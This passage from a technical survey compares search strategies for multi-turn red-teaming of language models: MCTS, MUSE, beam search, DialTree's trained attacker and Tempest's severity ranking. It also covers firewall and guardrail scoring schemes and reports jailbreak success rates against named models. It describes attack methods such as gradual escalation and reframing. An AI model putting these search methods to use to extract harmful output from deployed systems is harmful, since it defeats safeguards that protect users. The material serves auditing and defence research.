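4. **Backing up.** The search records the final result, and one more visit, at every node on the path back to the root.

The usual selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees". For a conversation $s$ and a possible next move $u$, it calculates

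$$\text{UCT}(s,u) = \frac{Q(s,u)}{N(s,u)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,u)}}$$

$Q(s,u)$ is the sum of the results from all rounds that took move $u$, and $N(s,u)$ is the number of those rounds, so the first term is the average result. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the parent. The second term is a bonus, scaled by the constant $c$, that shrinks as the search tries a move more often. An untried move has an unlimited bonus, so the search tries every available move at least once.

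Suppose $c$ is 1 and a parent has 10 visits and two children. Child A has 8 visits and an average result of 0.5, and child B has 2 visits and an average result of 0.3.

- A: $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 8} \approx 1.04$
- B: $0.3 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 2} \approx 1.37$

The search chooses B, even though A has done better so far, because two visits are weak evidence that B is worse. If the next simulation from B fails with a result of 0, B's value drops to about 1.09, which is still above A's value of about 1.05, so the search tries B again. After a second failure, it returns to A.

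The choice depends heavily on $c$. In this example, any value below about 0.37 selects A. The constant also has to suit the judge's scale. If the same results were scored from 0 to 10, the averages would be 5 and 3, and a $c$ of 1 would select A because the bonus would be too small to change the choice.

For red-teaming, MCTS has the advantage of needing a score only at the end of a conversation. A harmless opening gets credit if the conversations that follow from it end in harmful output, which addresses the slow-starter problem. MCTS also concentrates calls where results are promising.

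The main difficulty is the number of target calls required. A program can simulate thousands of board games quickly, but each simulated turn here requires a call to the target. With 96 calls and twelve turns per conversation, the search gets eight simulations if they all begin near the root, and perhaps a few more if some begin deeper. Few nodes would get enough visits for their average scores to be reliable.

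Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure. If one in ten continuations of a branch ends in the most severe failure and the rest are harmless, the branch averages only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then ranks below a branch that reliably produces mild failures scored at 0.3, even though a tester searching for the worst case would prefer the first. Backing up the highest score instead of the average would fix this, but a single mistaken high score would then make a whole branch look good.

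### MUSE

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies MCTS to attacks of up to five turns. The tree branches over types of conversational move, not exact wordings. The moves broaden the topic, divide it into parts or change its framing, and a separate model writes a user turn to fit the selected move.

After each reply, the system asks the target the original harmful question in the context of the conversation so far. The judge scores the answer to that question, not the conversational reply. Each turn therefore requires two calls to the target, one to continue the conversation and one for the check. The text says the result comes at the end of the dialogue, while the pseudocode checks for success at every turn and stops when it finds one. The two descriptions are consistent if the check decides when a conversation ends and the search records the result only then.

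In the formal description, higher rewards mean worse violations, but the judge's scale runs from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). A score below 5 counts as a successful attack and gives a reward of 1, and any other score gives 0. Yan and colleagues chose this cutoff by comparing the judge with human labels on 500 replies. Agreement was 88.8% at 5 and lower at every other cutoff from 2 to 7.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on five targets, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It succeeded on an average of 37.8% of tasks from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, against 20.9% for ActorAttack. On a second set, JailbreakBench, the rates were 28.6% and 13.4%. On HarmBench, the method's success rate ranged from 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

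These results don't show how much the tree search contributes. MUSE used an uncensored 30-billion-parameter model to write its user turns, while ActorAttack used GPT-4o, which may have declined to write some attacks. The ablations kept the search and removed one of the three types of move at a time, which lowered the success rate against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench from 35.8% to between 29.1% and 30.7%. Replacing the model that generates the moves with a 7-billion-parameter one reduced the rate on JailbreakBench from 22.2% to 15.4%. The quality of the proposed moves clearly matters, but measuring what MCTS adds would require a comparison with a version that picks its moves at random.

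UCT probably contributed little to many of the successful attacks, because they came before it had useful statistics. A successful attack took 5.15 model calls on average against Llama-3-70B and 7.46 against GPT-4o. Even if those figures count only calls to the target, that is about the length of one or two conversations. Successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 26.08 calls on average. If that average leaves out the failed searches, which were 94% of the total on that target, the number of calls needed to find a successful attack is much higher.

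### Monte Carlo beam search

Jao and Lampinen propose, but do not test, combining playouts with a beam. They take the method, Monte Carlo beam search, from a 2012 paper by Tristan Cazenave. It keeps a fixed number of branches and ranks them by the results of their playouts. In a red-teaming audit, the auditor and target would continue each candidate conversation to the turn limit, and the judge would score the ending. A branch like C could then stay in the beam despite its harmless opening.

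With four branches, two candidates each and twelve turns, running one full playout for every candidate would raise the total from 96 target calls to 624. One playout is also a noisy estimate, because the same branch might end differently the next time.

To run fewer playouts, Jao and Lampinen suggest scoring most candidates with a learned predictor of later severity and running real playouts only where the predictions are close. The same predictor could give MCTS initial values for new nodes. They expect better search to help most with behaviours that current methods rarely elicit, since there is little left to gain on the others.

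### Searching during training instead

All these methods repeat the search for every new target. DialTree searches in advance, while training its attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker first learns from 397 example conversations, then trains on 500 harmful goals using reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely.

For each goal, the attacker grows a tree of conversations with a small target, Llama-3.2-1B. At each of up to five turns, it writes four candidate messages for every live branch. The procedure removes malformed and off-topic messages, then keeps at most 32 nodes per turn, chosen at random rather than by severity. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a classifier finds any reply harmful, and 0 otherwise. Training favours conversations that earned higher rewards than others with the same goal. Because many of these conversations share their early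 turns, comparing them helps to show which later turn changed the outcome.

At test time, the trained attacker holds one conversation of up to five turns, generating one candidate per turn without tree search. Across twelve targets, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench tasks, about 44 percentage points above X-Teaming, the next best method. Most of these targets were much larger than the model it was trained against, so what it learned transfers to larger models.

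*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* separates the effect of the tree from the rest of the training, using a smaller setup with 200 goals and two candidates per branch. On five closed models, the attacker's average success rate was about 35% after learning from the examples alone. Reinforcement learning without a tree raised this to 68.7%, and adding the tree raised it to 77.3%. The tree seems to help, but most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The tree's 8.6-point gain is also uncertain, because repeated training runs of the full method had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points on those targets.

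The tree also needs pruning to be useful. On three open targets, the average was 76% with both, 66% with pruning alone, and 51% with the tree alone. The conversations became more diverse as the number of candidates per branch rose from one to four, but less diverse at eight, when the attacker began to write similar turns.

Training the attacker requires many target calls upfront. With these settings, one tree takes at most 340 calls, so ten passes over 500 goals could take up to 1.7 million. These calls go to a small model that the tester can run locally, and the trained attacker can then test any number of targets. The approach makes most sense for a tester with many targets and a stable definition of failure. An attacker trained to elicit harmful instructions would probably need retraining for an audit of flattery.

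### Time, cost and scores

The methods differ in waiting time as well as in number of calls. Restarts and beam search can each send eight target calls at once, so 96 calls take twelve rounds. Best-first search with two candidates per branch takes 48 rounds, and a strictly sequential MCTS takes 96. The table assumes twelve turns, with a width of four and two candidates per branch where the method uses them.

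| Method | Target calls at once | Total target calls | Score needed during the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 8 | Fixed: conversations × turns | No |
| Rollback by the auditor | 1 | Varies, up to the limit | No, the auditor decides |
| Beam search | 8 | Fixed: 96 | Yes, at every turn |
| Best-first search | 2 | Varies, up to a chosen budget | Yes, for every new node |
| MCTS | 1 | Varies with the length of playouts | No, only at the end |
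| Monte Carlo beam search | 8 | Fixed: 624 with one playout each | No, only at the end of playouts |
| Trained attacker | 1 per conversation | 12 per conversation, plus training | Not after training |

The tester can shorten the wait by extending several branches at once in best-first search, or by running several simulations at once in MCTS. The search then makes each choice before the other calls have finished, so it relies on slightly older results. A tester with many scenarios can also run one sequential search per scenario in parallel, so the delay matters most when there are only a few scenarios.

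A fixed number of calls per target makes two audits easier to compare. If one target received 40 calls and another received 400 because it seemed more promising, their peak scores reflect different amounts of search effort.

Restarts are a useful control for the other methods because they need no scoring rule. A tester can run the same attacker with the search and with restarts, allowing each the same number of target calls, much as Lin and colleagues compared their search with repeated sampling. If the search doesn't find more failures than the restarts, it isn't worth the extra complexity.

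## Maximum and cumulative severity as ranking rules

Beam search and best-first search rank each branch by a single number, but a judge that scores each reply gives a branch one severity score per turn. The tester therefore has to choose how to combine these scores.

### Five rules and three conversations

For a branch with scores $r_1, \dots, r_t$, the obvious choices are:

- The maximum, $M_t = \max(r_1, \dots, r_t)$, is the score of the worst reply so far.
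- The sum, $C_t = r_1 + \dots + r_t$, is the cumulative severity.
- The mean, $C_t / t$, is the average severity per turn.
- The latest score, $r_t$, leaves out everything before the last reply.
- The maximum with the sum as tie-breaker compares branches by $M_t$, and by $C_t$ only when their maxima are equal.

Suppose a judge scores each reply in three conversations from 0 to 10. In the late conversation, the target gives two harmless replies and then a seriously harmful one (0, 0, 8). In the steady conversation, it gives three mildly bad replies (4, 4, 4). In the recovered conversation, it fails badly in its first reply and then behaves well again (7, 1, 0).

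| Rule | Late (0, 0, 8) | Steady (4, 4, 4) | Recovered (7, 1, 0) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 4 | 7 | Late, recovered, steady |
| Sum | 8 | 12 | 8 | Steady, then the other two tied |
| Mean | 2.7 | 4 | 2.7 | Steady, then the other two tied |
| Latest score | 8 | 4 | 0 | Late, steady, recovered |
| Maximum, then sum | 8, then 8 | 4, then 12 | 7, then 8 | Late, recovered, steady |

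With a beam width of 2, ranking by maximum severity drops the steady conversation, and ranking by latest score drops the recovered one. Ranking by the sum keeps the steady conversation, but the other two tie for the remaining place.

Some rules compromise between the maximum and the mean. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), which looks for hidden escalation in chatbot conversations, scores individual tokens and tries several ways of combining those scores into one per dialogue, including averaging the highest few. Averaging the two highest turn scores here gives all three conversations a 4.

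Like branch C in the earlier example, the late conversation would drop out of a beam of two before reaching its high score, whichever rule the search used. Choosing between rules that use only past scores can't fix the slow-starter problem, but it does affect how the search ranks branches that have already scored something.

### When the choice makes a difference

In beam search, the mean and the sum always keep the same branches, because the search compares only branches of equal length. They differ in best-first search, which compares conversations of different lengths. Five replies that score 3 each have a higher sum than two that score 6 each (15 against 12), but a lower mean. The mean can also fall, so a best-first search that ranks by it can eventually leave a stalled branch, though more slowly than one that ranks by the latest score.

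The maximum often fails to separate siblings, the children of one parent. If the highest score on the parent's branch is 7 and its two children score 6 and 0, both children have a maximum of 7 and tie, even though the target is still misbehaving in one and has refused in the other. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, and with those the search keeps the child whose user turn the attacker wrote first.

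These ties become more common as conversations get longer. Suppose scores have no upward or downward trend and no two are equal. With $t$ scores on the parent and one on each of two children, each of the $t + 2$ scores is equally likely to be the highest. The children tie whenever the highest score is one of the parent's, which happens with probability $t/(t+2)$. That is 33% after one turn, 71% after five and 85% after eleven. Ties would be less common in conversations that escalate steadily, and more common with a coarse scale or a beam that has already selected parents for their high peaks. If the parent has already scored 10 out of 10, its children always tie because they can't score higher.

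Adding the sum as a tie-breaker solves this. Siblings share all their earlier scores, so the one with the higher latest score also has the higher total. The sum, the mean, the latest score and the maximum with a tie-breaker therefore rank siblings in the same order, and their rankings can differ only for branches with different parents.

In greedy selection, which has a width of 1, all the candidates at each turn are siblings, so those four rules produce the same search and only the plain maximum can produce a different one. Comparing ranking rules requires a width of at least 2.

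### Recovered targets and steady lapses

A conversation's maximum severity never falls, so a branch keeps its high rank after the target has recovered. A conversation that reached 7 and then produced only refusals still outranks one that scored 2, 4 and 6 and whose severity is rising.

Every descendant of a conversation inherits its peak score, so one recovered conversation can fill the beam. Suppose a twelve-turn search has a beam width of 4 and generates two candidates per branch. After turn 3, the recovered conversation is in the beam and no other branch has reached 7. Both of its children stay in the beam at turn 4, and their four children fill it at turn 5 unless another branch has reached 7 by then. If they do fill it, the remaining seven turns use 56 of the search's 96 target calls to continue a conversation in which the target has stopped misbehaving.

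A target's behaviour can improve again after it has worsened. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities such as mania or depression. Each conversation had up to ten turns, and a judge scored the chatbot's behaviour at every turn from 1 to 10. Grouping the conversations by how their scores changed produced four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and a rise followed by a decline. Ranking by maximum score works well for early escalation that persists but badly for a rise followed by a decline, because a conversation that peaked at 7 and returned to 1 ranks the same as one that stayed at 7.

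The sum can't fall either if the lowest score is 0, but a branch where the model has recovered stops gaining points, so other branches can catch up. A branch that gains 4 points per turn closes a gap of 8 in two turns. Ranking by the latest score responds to a recovery immediately, which can be too fast. It places a branch that scored 7, 8 and 1 below one that scored 2, 2 and 2, although one refusal after two serious failures may be only random variation.

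Summing severity scores can rank a conversation with many mild lapses above one with a single serious failure. A conversation with twelve replies that each score 1 totals 12, so it ranks above one with eleven harmless replies and one that scores 10. If the tester is looking for the most severe failure, the search may use its budget on conversations in which the target is always slightly too accommodating but never fails seriously.

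The sum also treats the steps of the scale as equal, although the scores may be only ordered labels. Changing the 4s to 2s, for example, cuts the steady conversation's total from 12 to 6 and moves it from first to last, while the ranking by maximum stays the same. To check for this problem, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated their main analysis with a statistical model that uses only the order of the scores, and they reached the same broad conclusions. Those conclusions concern averages over many conversations, though, and the ranking of two particular branches can depend much more on the spacing of the scale. A tester can check this by relabelling the scores in a few plausible ways and seeing whether the search keeps the same branches.

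### What a past peak is worth

If an audit reports the highest score from the whole search, dropping the recovered conversation doesn't lose its 7, because the search has already recorded every past peak. Keeping the conversation helps only if a later reply beats the best score found so far, which in the example is the late conversation's 8.

A branch's past scores therefore matter only for predicting its future scores. Jao and Lampinen predict discounted future scores directly, while a search that ranks by the maximum or the sum uses past scores as the predictor. A past failure by the target could be a good sign for the attacker, because the target has already accepted the premise of the conversation. It could also be a bad sign if the attacker has used up its best approach.

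An experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues gives some evidence that past failures affect later replies. They took about 500 conversations and found the first reply in each that scored at least 7. They then continued each conversation twice, once with that reply unchanged and once with a safer version in its place. The safer version lowered the score of the next reply. Over five further turns, scores in the two continuations differed by about 0.4 points on average, with no clear sign that the gap was closing.

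One bad reply does seem to make later ones worse, and the effect lasts. But 0.4 points is small compared with the gap between a 7 and a 1, and a conversation ranked by its maximum keeps its 7 even if every later reply scores a 1. The experiment also measured average scores, while a search for the worst case depends on the highest ones.

A high past score may predict high later scores without causing them, because it may only reflect that the target handles the topic badly. This helps a tester decide which topics to explore, but it is less useful for choosing between branches within one search, where every branch has the same target and scenario.

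The sum is better justified when the tester cares about the total. If the harm is growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, ten mildly encouraging replies may be worse than one that goes too far. The points already on a branch then count toward its final result, so a branch with a high total is worth keeping even if its next few replies add little.

### Tempest's running total

Tempest ranks branches by summed severity, which Zhou and Arel call cumulative vulnerability. They argue that the attacker can use partial answers in later turns, and that these answers build up until the target complies fully. On this view, the sum measures how much the target has already revealed.

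This prediction is reasonable, but Tempest's shared pool counts somewhat against it, because the pool gives branches with low totals the same material as branches with high ones. The branches still differ in the target's context, which includes its own earlier partial compliance.

Zhou and Arel describe success in two ways. In their task definition, an attack succeeds if any reply scores 10 or if the total score exceeds a preset threshold, whose value they don't give. In their description of the method, only conversations with a reply that scores 10 count towards the success rate.

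The difference could be large. With a threshold of 11, the steady conversation would succeed with a total of 12, while the late and recovered conversations would fail with 8 each. If only a reply that scores 10 counts as a success, all three fail. A threshold on the total also becomes easier to reach as conversations get longer. Replies that score 4 each pass a threshold of 11 by turn 3, and replies that score 1 each pass it by turn 12. A success rate based on a total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the turn limit.

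Tempest's cumulative ranking places a branch with four replies that each score 4 above one with three harmless replies followed by a 9. If only a 10 counts as success, the lower-ranked branch has come much closer. The ranking then makes sense only if repeated partial compliance predicts a 10 better than one near miss does. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) also stops an attack and counts a success when one reply scores 10.

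### Peak + Accumulation

People who build defences also need to combine the risk scores for each turn into one score for the conversation, so that they can decide whether to block it. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) addresses this problem for firewalls that sit between an application and a language model. Such a firewall has to decide quickly and without calling another model, so it searches each user message for suspicious phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to give the model a new role. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

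Corll shows that the obvious way to combine these scores, a weighted average that gives later turns more weight, fails on persistent attacks. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation lasts and never reaches the firewall's blocking threshold of 0.7. Of nine handwritten attacks, five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and were not blocked, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

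Corll also states that a persistent attack gets the same average as a single suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, but Corll's own formula gives different averages. If only the last of four messages scores 0.5, the weighted average is 0.17. Averaging ranks the persistent attack above the isolated message, but neither reaches the threshold. The maximum would also miss the persistent attack, because its highest score is 0.5.

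Corll's replacement starts with the peak and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{m}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1) + e + q\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of message $i$, $n$ is the number of messages, $m$ is the number of messages that scored above zero, and $c$ is the number of different categories that appeared. If no categories appeared, the formula leaves out the $c$ term. The bonus $e$ is 0.2 if the scores rose strictly over the last three or more messages, and $q$ is 0.7 if the user kept sending nearly the same message. Both are otherwise 0.

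A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 in one category now gets $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$, and the firewall blocks it. A conversation of three clean messages followed by one that scores 0.3 gets $0.3 + 0.45 \times 0.25 \approx 0.41$, and the firewall allows it.

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. Nearly all the harmless ones were real exchanges with ChatGPT. All but nine of the attacks were artificial, assembled from suspicious sentences in a public collection of adversarial prompts. The formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations.

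These error rates depend heavily on how the weights combine to reach the threshold. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the share of attacks caught from 77.4% to 89.8%. Corll explains that two of the categories have a weight of 0.3, so with a factor of 0.4, a persistent attack in either one reaches the threshold of 0.7 exactly. The increase comes from that arithmetic and is weak evidence of how attackers behave.

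Corll also tried the formula on two other datasets, one of gradually escalating attacks and one of social engineering, which the main results exclude. It caught none of these attacks because the messages contained no suspicious phrases. This limitation matters for red-teaming because multi-turn searches often try to find gradually escalating attacks.

The formula's persistence term is a share of the messages, so despite its name, the formula doesn't accumulate as a sum does. A fully persistent attack gets the same score after four messages as after twenty. Harmless opening messages also lower this share. Fifteen of the 54 missed attacks were escalating conversations that began with harmless turns.

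### Why detection rules don't transfer directly

Averaging scores fails for a firewall, which has to compare each conversation with a fixed threshold, because the average can't rise above the highest single score. This limit has no effect in a beam search, which only has to rank branches, because the mean ranks them in the same order as the sum.

Applying Corll's formula to the three example conversations shows another problem. With the scores divided by 10, and without the terms for categories and repeated messages, which have no equivalent in severity scores, the late conversation gets $0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95$ and the steady one gets $0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85$. The recovered conversation comes first with $0.7 + 0.30 = 1.00$, because the persistence term counts its reply that scored 1 as fully as a reply that scored 10. This is fine for a firewall, since a user who has made one serious attempt and one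 weak one deserves suspicion, but a search would choose the branch in which the target has just stopped misbehaving. The cap at 1 also creates ties among the worst branches, which is a problem for a search that has to choose between them, though not for a firewall that blocks them all.

Corll scores the user's messages, while a red-teaming judge scores the target's replies. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some detection datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak when the user attempts one, and others only when the model complies. Every branch of a red-teaming search contains an attempt, so a score that detects attempts can't distinguish between the branches.

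*THRD* (2026), another defence, adds a penalty when the risk score has not fallen for several turns, and once it refuses a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. The permanent refusal makes sense for a defence because a user with a harmful goal is likely to keep pursuing it. But a search that treated one high score as permanent would have the same problem as ranking by the maximum.

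The bonus that both defences add for rising scores is the part most likely to transfer to search. A small bonus of this kind could separate a branch that scored 2, 4 and 6 from one that scored 6, 4 and 2, which have the same maximum, sum and mean. Ranking by the latest score would also separate them. Whether rising scores predict higher peaks in red-teaming is an open question, but they are at least a more plausible signal than the number of turns that scored above zero.

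### Judging the whole conversation

All these rules work only if the turn scores contain the relevant information, and sometimes the scores don't. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a failure in which the conversation as a whole breaks a policy although every turn, judged alone, stays below the risk threshold. A user might ask a series of narrow technical questions whose answers are each acceptable but together form a prohibited procedure. Or a chatbot might reveal several unremarkable facts about a person that together identify them.

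The maximum misses these failures by definition. The sum catches them only if the individual replies get small positive scores. If the judge correctly gives each fragment a 0, the total is also 0, and no rule for combining the scores can detect the failure, so the judge has to score the fragments together.

Reading the whole transcript can work very well, at least on artificial data. Mishra and colleagues built a test set of eight-turn conversations in which each unsafe conversation has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They measured how often a method scores a random unsafe conversation above a random safe one, where guessing would get 50%. A fixed weighted combination of three signals (topic drift, information revealed and growing compliance) reached about 60%, while GPT-4o-mini, reading the full transcript, reached close to 100%. The conversations come from templates, which probably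 makes them easier to separate than real ones.

In more natural conversations, turn scores and whole-conversation scores often agree. In the mental-health audit, one judge scored each exchange without seeing the rest, and another scored the complete conversation. A conversation's average turn score correlated with its overall score at 0.87, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in overall scores. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, and some may come from using different judge models.

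This correlation is limited evidence that the average can rank branches during a search. It covers nine chatbots and thirty kinds of user, with behaviour that ranged from consistently safe to consistently harmful, and even a rough score can separate such different conversations. The branches in a beam have the same target and scenario and often share most of their turns, so the two measures could still disagree about which of four similar branches is worst. The correlation also applies only to the average, so it doesn't show whether the maximum would track the overall score better or worse.

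Weilnhammer and colleagues had a good reason to score turns separately. If the judge had read everything up to each turn, a rise in the score might have reflected the longer transcript rather than a change in the chatbot's latest reply. They acknowledge that their turn scores can't show how earlier context changes the meaning of a reply. For instance, reassurance may be harmless once but harmful when the chatbot repeats it to someone who keeps asking for it to avoid a fear.

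*TRACE*, a defence that reasons about the conversation before replying, takes the opposite approach. Its rubric gives one score from 1 to 5 to the conversation up to the latest user message:

| Score | State of the conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, but a believable harmless purpose |
| 3 | Moving in a harmful direction, but the latest message can still get a harmless answer |
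| 4 | A disguised request that a natural answer could satisfy only with harmful content |
| 5 | Openly harmful intent |

The model also lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a false claim of authority, but the rubric includes an explicit instruction not to base the score on how many it finds. Two conversations with the same number of signs can therefore get different scores if only one contains a request for harmful content.

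A score of 3 matters for search because it marks a conversation that has produced no harm yet but might on the next turn. A judge that reads only the latest reply would give that branch a 0.

Still, a tester shouldn't use this rubric unchanged to rank branches. It rates the user's intent, which in red-teaming is harmful by design, so many branches would soon score 4 or 5 whatever the target did. It also treats repeated attempts after a refusal as strong evidence of an attack. A branch in which the target has refused five times in a row would therefore score high, although it's probably one of the worst branches to extend. A version for search would have to rate what the target has provided so far, or how close it seems to providing more.

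If a judge scores the whole conversation after every turn, the tester should rank branches by their latest score, not by the sum of their scores. Suppose the target fails only at turn 1 of a three-turn conversation, and the judge gives a 7 after every turn because the conversation still contains that failure. The total is 21, which counts one failure three times. If the same failure happens at turn 3 instead, the scores are 0, 0 and 7, and the total is 7.

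The rubric then determines what the ranking rule otherwise would, and writing it down at least makes the choice visible. If the score is for the worst thing the target has done, it behaves like a maximum and can't fall after a recovery. If it is for the total harm, it behaves like a sum, but without the assumption that two replies scored 4 are as bad as one scored 8. If it is for how the target is behaving now, given everything that came before, it behaves like the latest score with context.

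At turn 12, a judge that scores the whole conversation reads twelve exchanges instead of just the latest one. Over a twelve-turn search with eight candidates per turn, it reads 624 exchanges instead of 96, although software that reuses earlier processing of the shared opening turns can reduce the computation.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to run the same conversation search twice, once ranked by the maximum score and once by the sum. Zhou and Arel vary the number of branches in Tempest but always rank them by the total. A student project on mental-health conversations used both the maximum and the sum to rank its beam, so its results don't show the effect of either one alone. Jao and Lampinen come closest to a controlled test of ranking rules, because four of their five methods use the same beam search and differ only in how they choose which conversations to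 keep. Those four rules are random choice, two learned predictors and a judge's forecast of the next few turns, so none ranks by the highest or total score so far.

In the experiment, the tester would keep the attacker, target, judge, scenarios, width and turn limit the same, change only the ranking rule, and compare peak scores. One condition should be random selection, since a rule that doesn't beat it adds nothing. The tester should use a width of at least 2, for the reason given earlier, and fix the tie-breaking method in advance, because the plain maximum may depend on it on most turns.

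A version that takes less work could use existing conversations. For each branch at a given turn, the tester would calculate its maximum, sum and latest score, then check which best predicts the highest score among its descendants. The comparison should stay within one audit, so that differences between scenarios don't make every rule look better than it is. It also needs branches that were kept at random, because a beam that ranks by one rule leaves no data on how the branches it dropped would have scored. Jao and Lampinen's random-selection audits would suit this well. There are 540 of them, covering 18 behaviours and three model sizes with ten repetitions each, and a judge scored every node afterwards.

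Until someone runs such a test, we can compare the rules only by their properties. For a search that reports the highest score it finds, the plain maximum is the hardest rule to defend, because it often produces ties and keeps branches where the target has recovered. A tie-breaker fixes only the ties. Ranking by the latest score avoids both problems but can drop a good branch after one refusal. A single refusal affects the sum less, but the sum works only if each step on the scale represents roughly the same increase in severity and the target's small lapses tend to lead to large ones.

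## Scores that predict where a conversation is heading

A branch is worth keeping if it may score high later, but past scores are only an indirect guide to that. Selecting by past scores misses branches like C, which opened with a 0 and later reached a 10. The alternative is to predict later scores directly.

### Value

In reinforcement learning, this prediction is called a value. Jao and Lampinen define the value of a conversation as the severity of its latest reply plus the severity of later replies, with a discount $\gamma$ for each turn of delay:

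$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a reply that scores 1 adds 0.9 if it comes on the next turn, 0.81 on the turn after that, and 0.31 eleven turns from now.

The later scores depend on what the attacker writes and how the target happens to reply, so the definition needs an assumption about both. Jao and Lampinen use two versions:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi,\; y \sim P}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

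$$V^{*}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{u} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[V^{*}(s')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's usual way of choosing a user turn $u$, $P$ is the target's distribution of replies $y$, and $s'$ is the conversation with that turn and reply added. $V^{\pi}$ averages over the turns the attacker would normally write, while $V^{*}$ assumes the attacker always writes the best next turn. Both recursively define the value of a conversation from the values of its continuations, so the calculation starts at the end of the tree and works back.

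Suppose a conversation's latest reply scores 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker tries two user turns, A and B, then two more after each, and the search ends.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reply | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Scores of its two continuations | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0 |
| Value, average over next turns | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.605 |
| Value, best next turn | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77 | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01 |

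The starting conversation has an average value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6425, or about 0.68, and a best-turn value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.01, or about 1.01. Ranking by the latest score keeps A, and ranking by the average value also keeps A, but only narrowly. Only ranking by the best-turn value keeps B, which leads to the score of 0.9. The best-turn value seems closer to what a red-teamer wants, since a search tries several turns and keeps the best.

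The maximum in $V^{*}$ is over user turns only, because the attacker can't choose the target's replies. Suppose each of two user turns has an even chance of drawing a reply that scores 1 or 0. The expected score is 0.5 whichever turn the attacker picks, but a tester who sends each turn once and takes the higher score gets 0.75 on average. A tree that samples one reply per user turn therefore tends to overstate the value of the best turn.

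### A discounted sum is not a peak

A branch's value is the discounted sum of its future scores, while an audit usually reports the highest score. With a discount factor of 0.9, a branch whose remaining scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 has a value of 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 = 1.084. A branch whose remaining scores are 0, 0 and 1 has a value of only 0.81, although its peak is much higher. This happens because the scores are added, and removing the discount doesn't fix it, since the totals are then 1.2 and 1.

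Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, compare two scoring rules using a program that moves through a grid of gold mines. The bottom row yields the highest total, 27.5. The top row yields 26.8 but includes the richest mine, worth 9. In ten training runs, a program that learned to maximise the total always took the bottom row. The program took the top row after they changed how it calculated value, replacing the sum of the present reward and the discounted value of what follows with the larger of the two.

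That replacement works only if outcomes are deterministic. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which a program receives a reward of 6 and then chooses between two gambles. One is equally likely to pay 12 or 0, and the other is equally likely to pay 9 or 7. The expected peak is 9 with the riskier gamble, because a payout of 0 still leaves the 6, and 8 with the safer one. The recursion averages each gamble's payouts before comparing them with the 6, so it values the riskier gamble at 6 and the safer one at 8, and wrongly picks the safer one.

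Veviurko and colleagues fix this by giving the value function the highest reward so far as an extra input. Red-teaming would need this version because the target's replies are random. For a search that reports only its highest score, the extra input should be the best score found on any branch, since a branch helps only if it beats that score. Jao and Lampinen did not test such a predictor.

The judge in their audits probably reduces the mismatch. It rates how strongly the target's replies so far show the behaviour, not just the latest reply, so the score is likely to stay high after a serious failure. If it does, the late failure scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 over four turns, and its value is 1.54, compared with 1.38 for four replies that each score 0.4. The mismatch then matters mainly near the turn limit. But such a score also counts an early failure again at every later turn, so a target that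 has recovered can keep a high value.

### A judge that forecasts

The tester can't calculate the value of an unfinished branch because its later turns don't exist yet. Playouts can estimate the value by continuing the conversation, but they use many target calls. A language model can instead read the branch and predict what comes next, which requires fewer target calls.

Jao and Lampinen have Claude Opus 4.8 score from 0 to 100 how strongly it expects the target to show the audited behaviour in the coming turns. The model receives the behaviour, a scoring guide, the target's system message and the transcript. Under its instructions, a branch can score high before the behaviour appears if the target is softening or has accepted the premise, but an auditor pushing hard should not raise the score if the target keeps refusing. The search uses the median of three scores.

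Unlike a judge that scores only current severity, a judge that predicts where the conversation is heading could give branch C's harmless opening a high score, if the transcript shows what the opening is meant to set up.

The forecast is not an estimate of $V$, because it has no discount and no fixed number of turns. The top of its scale also covers both a target that is about to show the behaviour and one that has already shown it fully, so the judge may be mixing forecasting with ordinary scoring.

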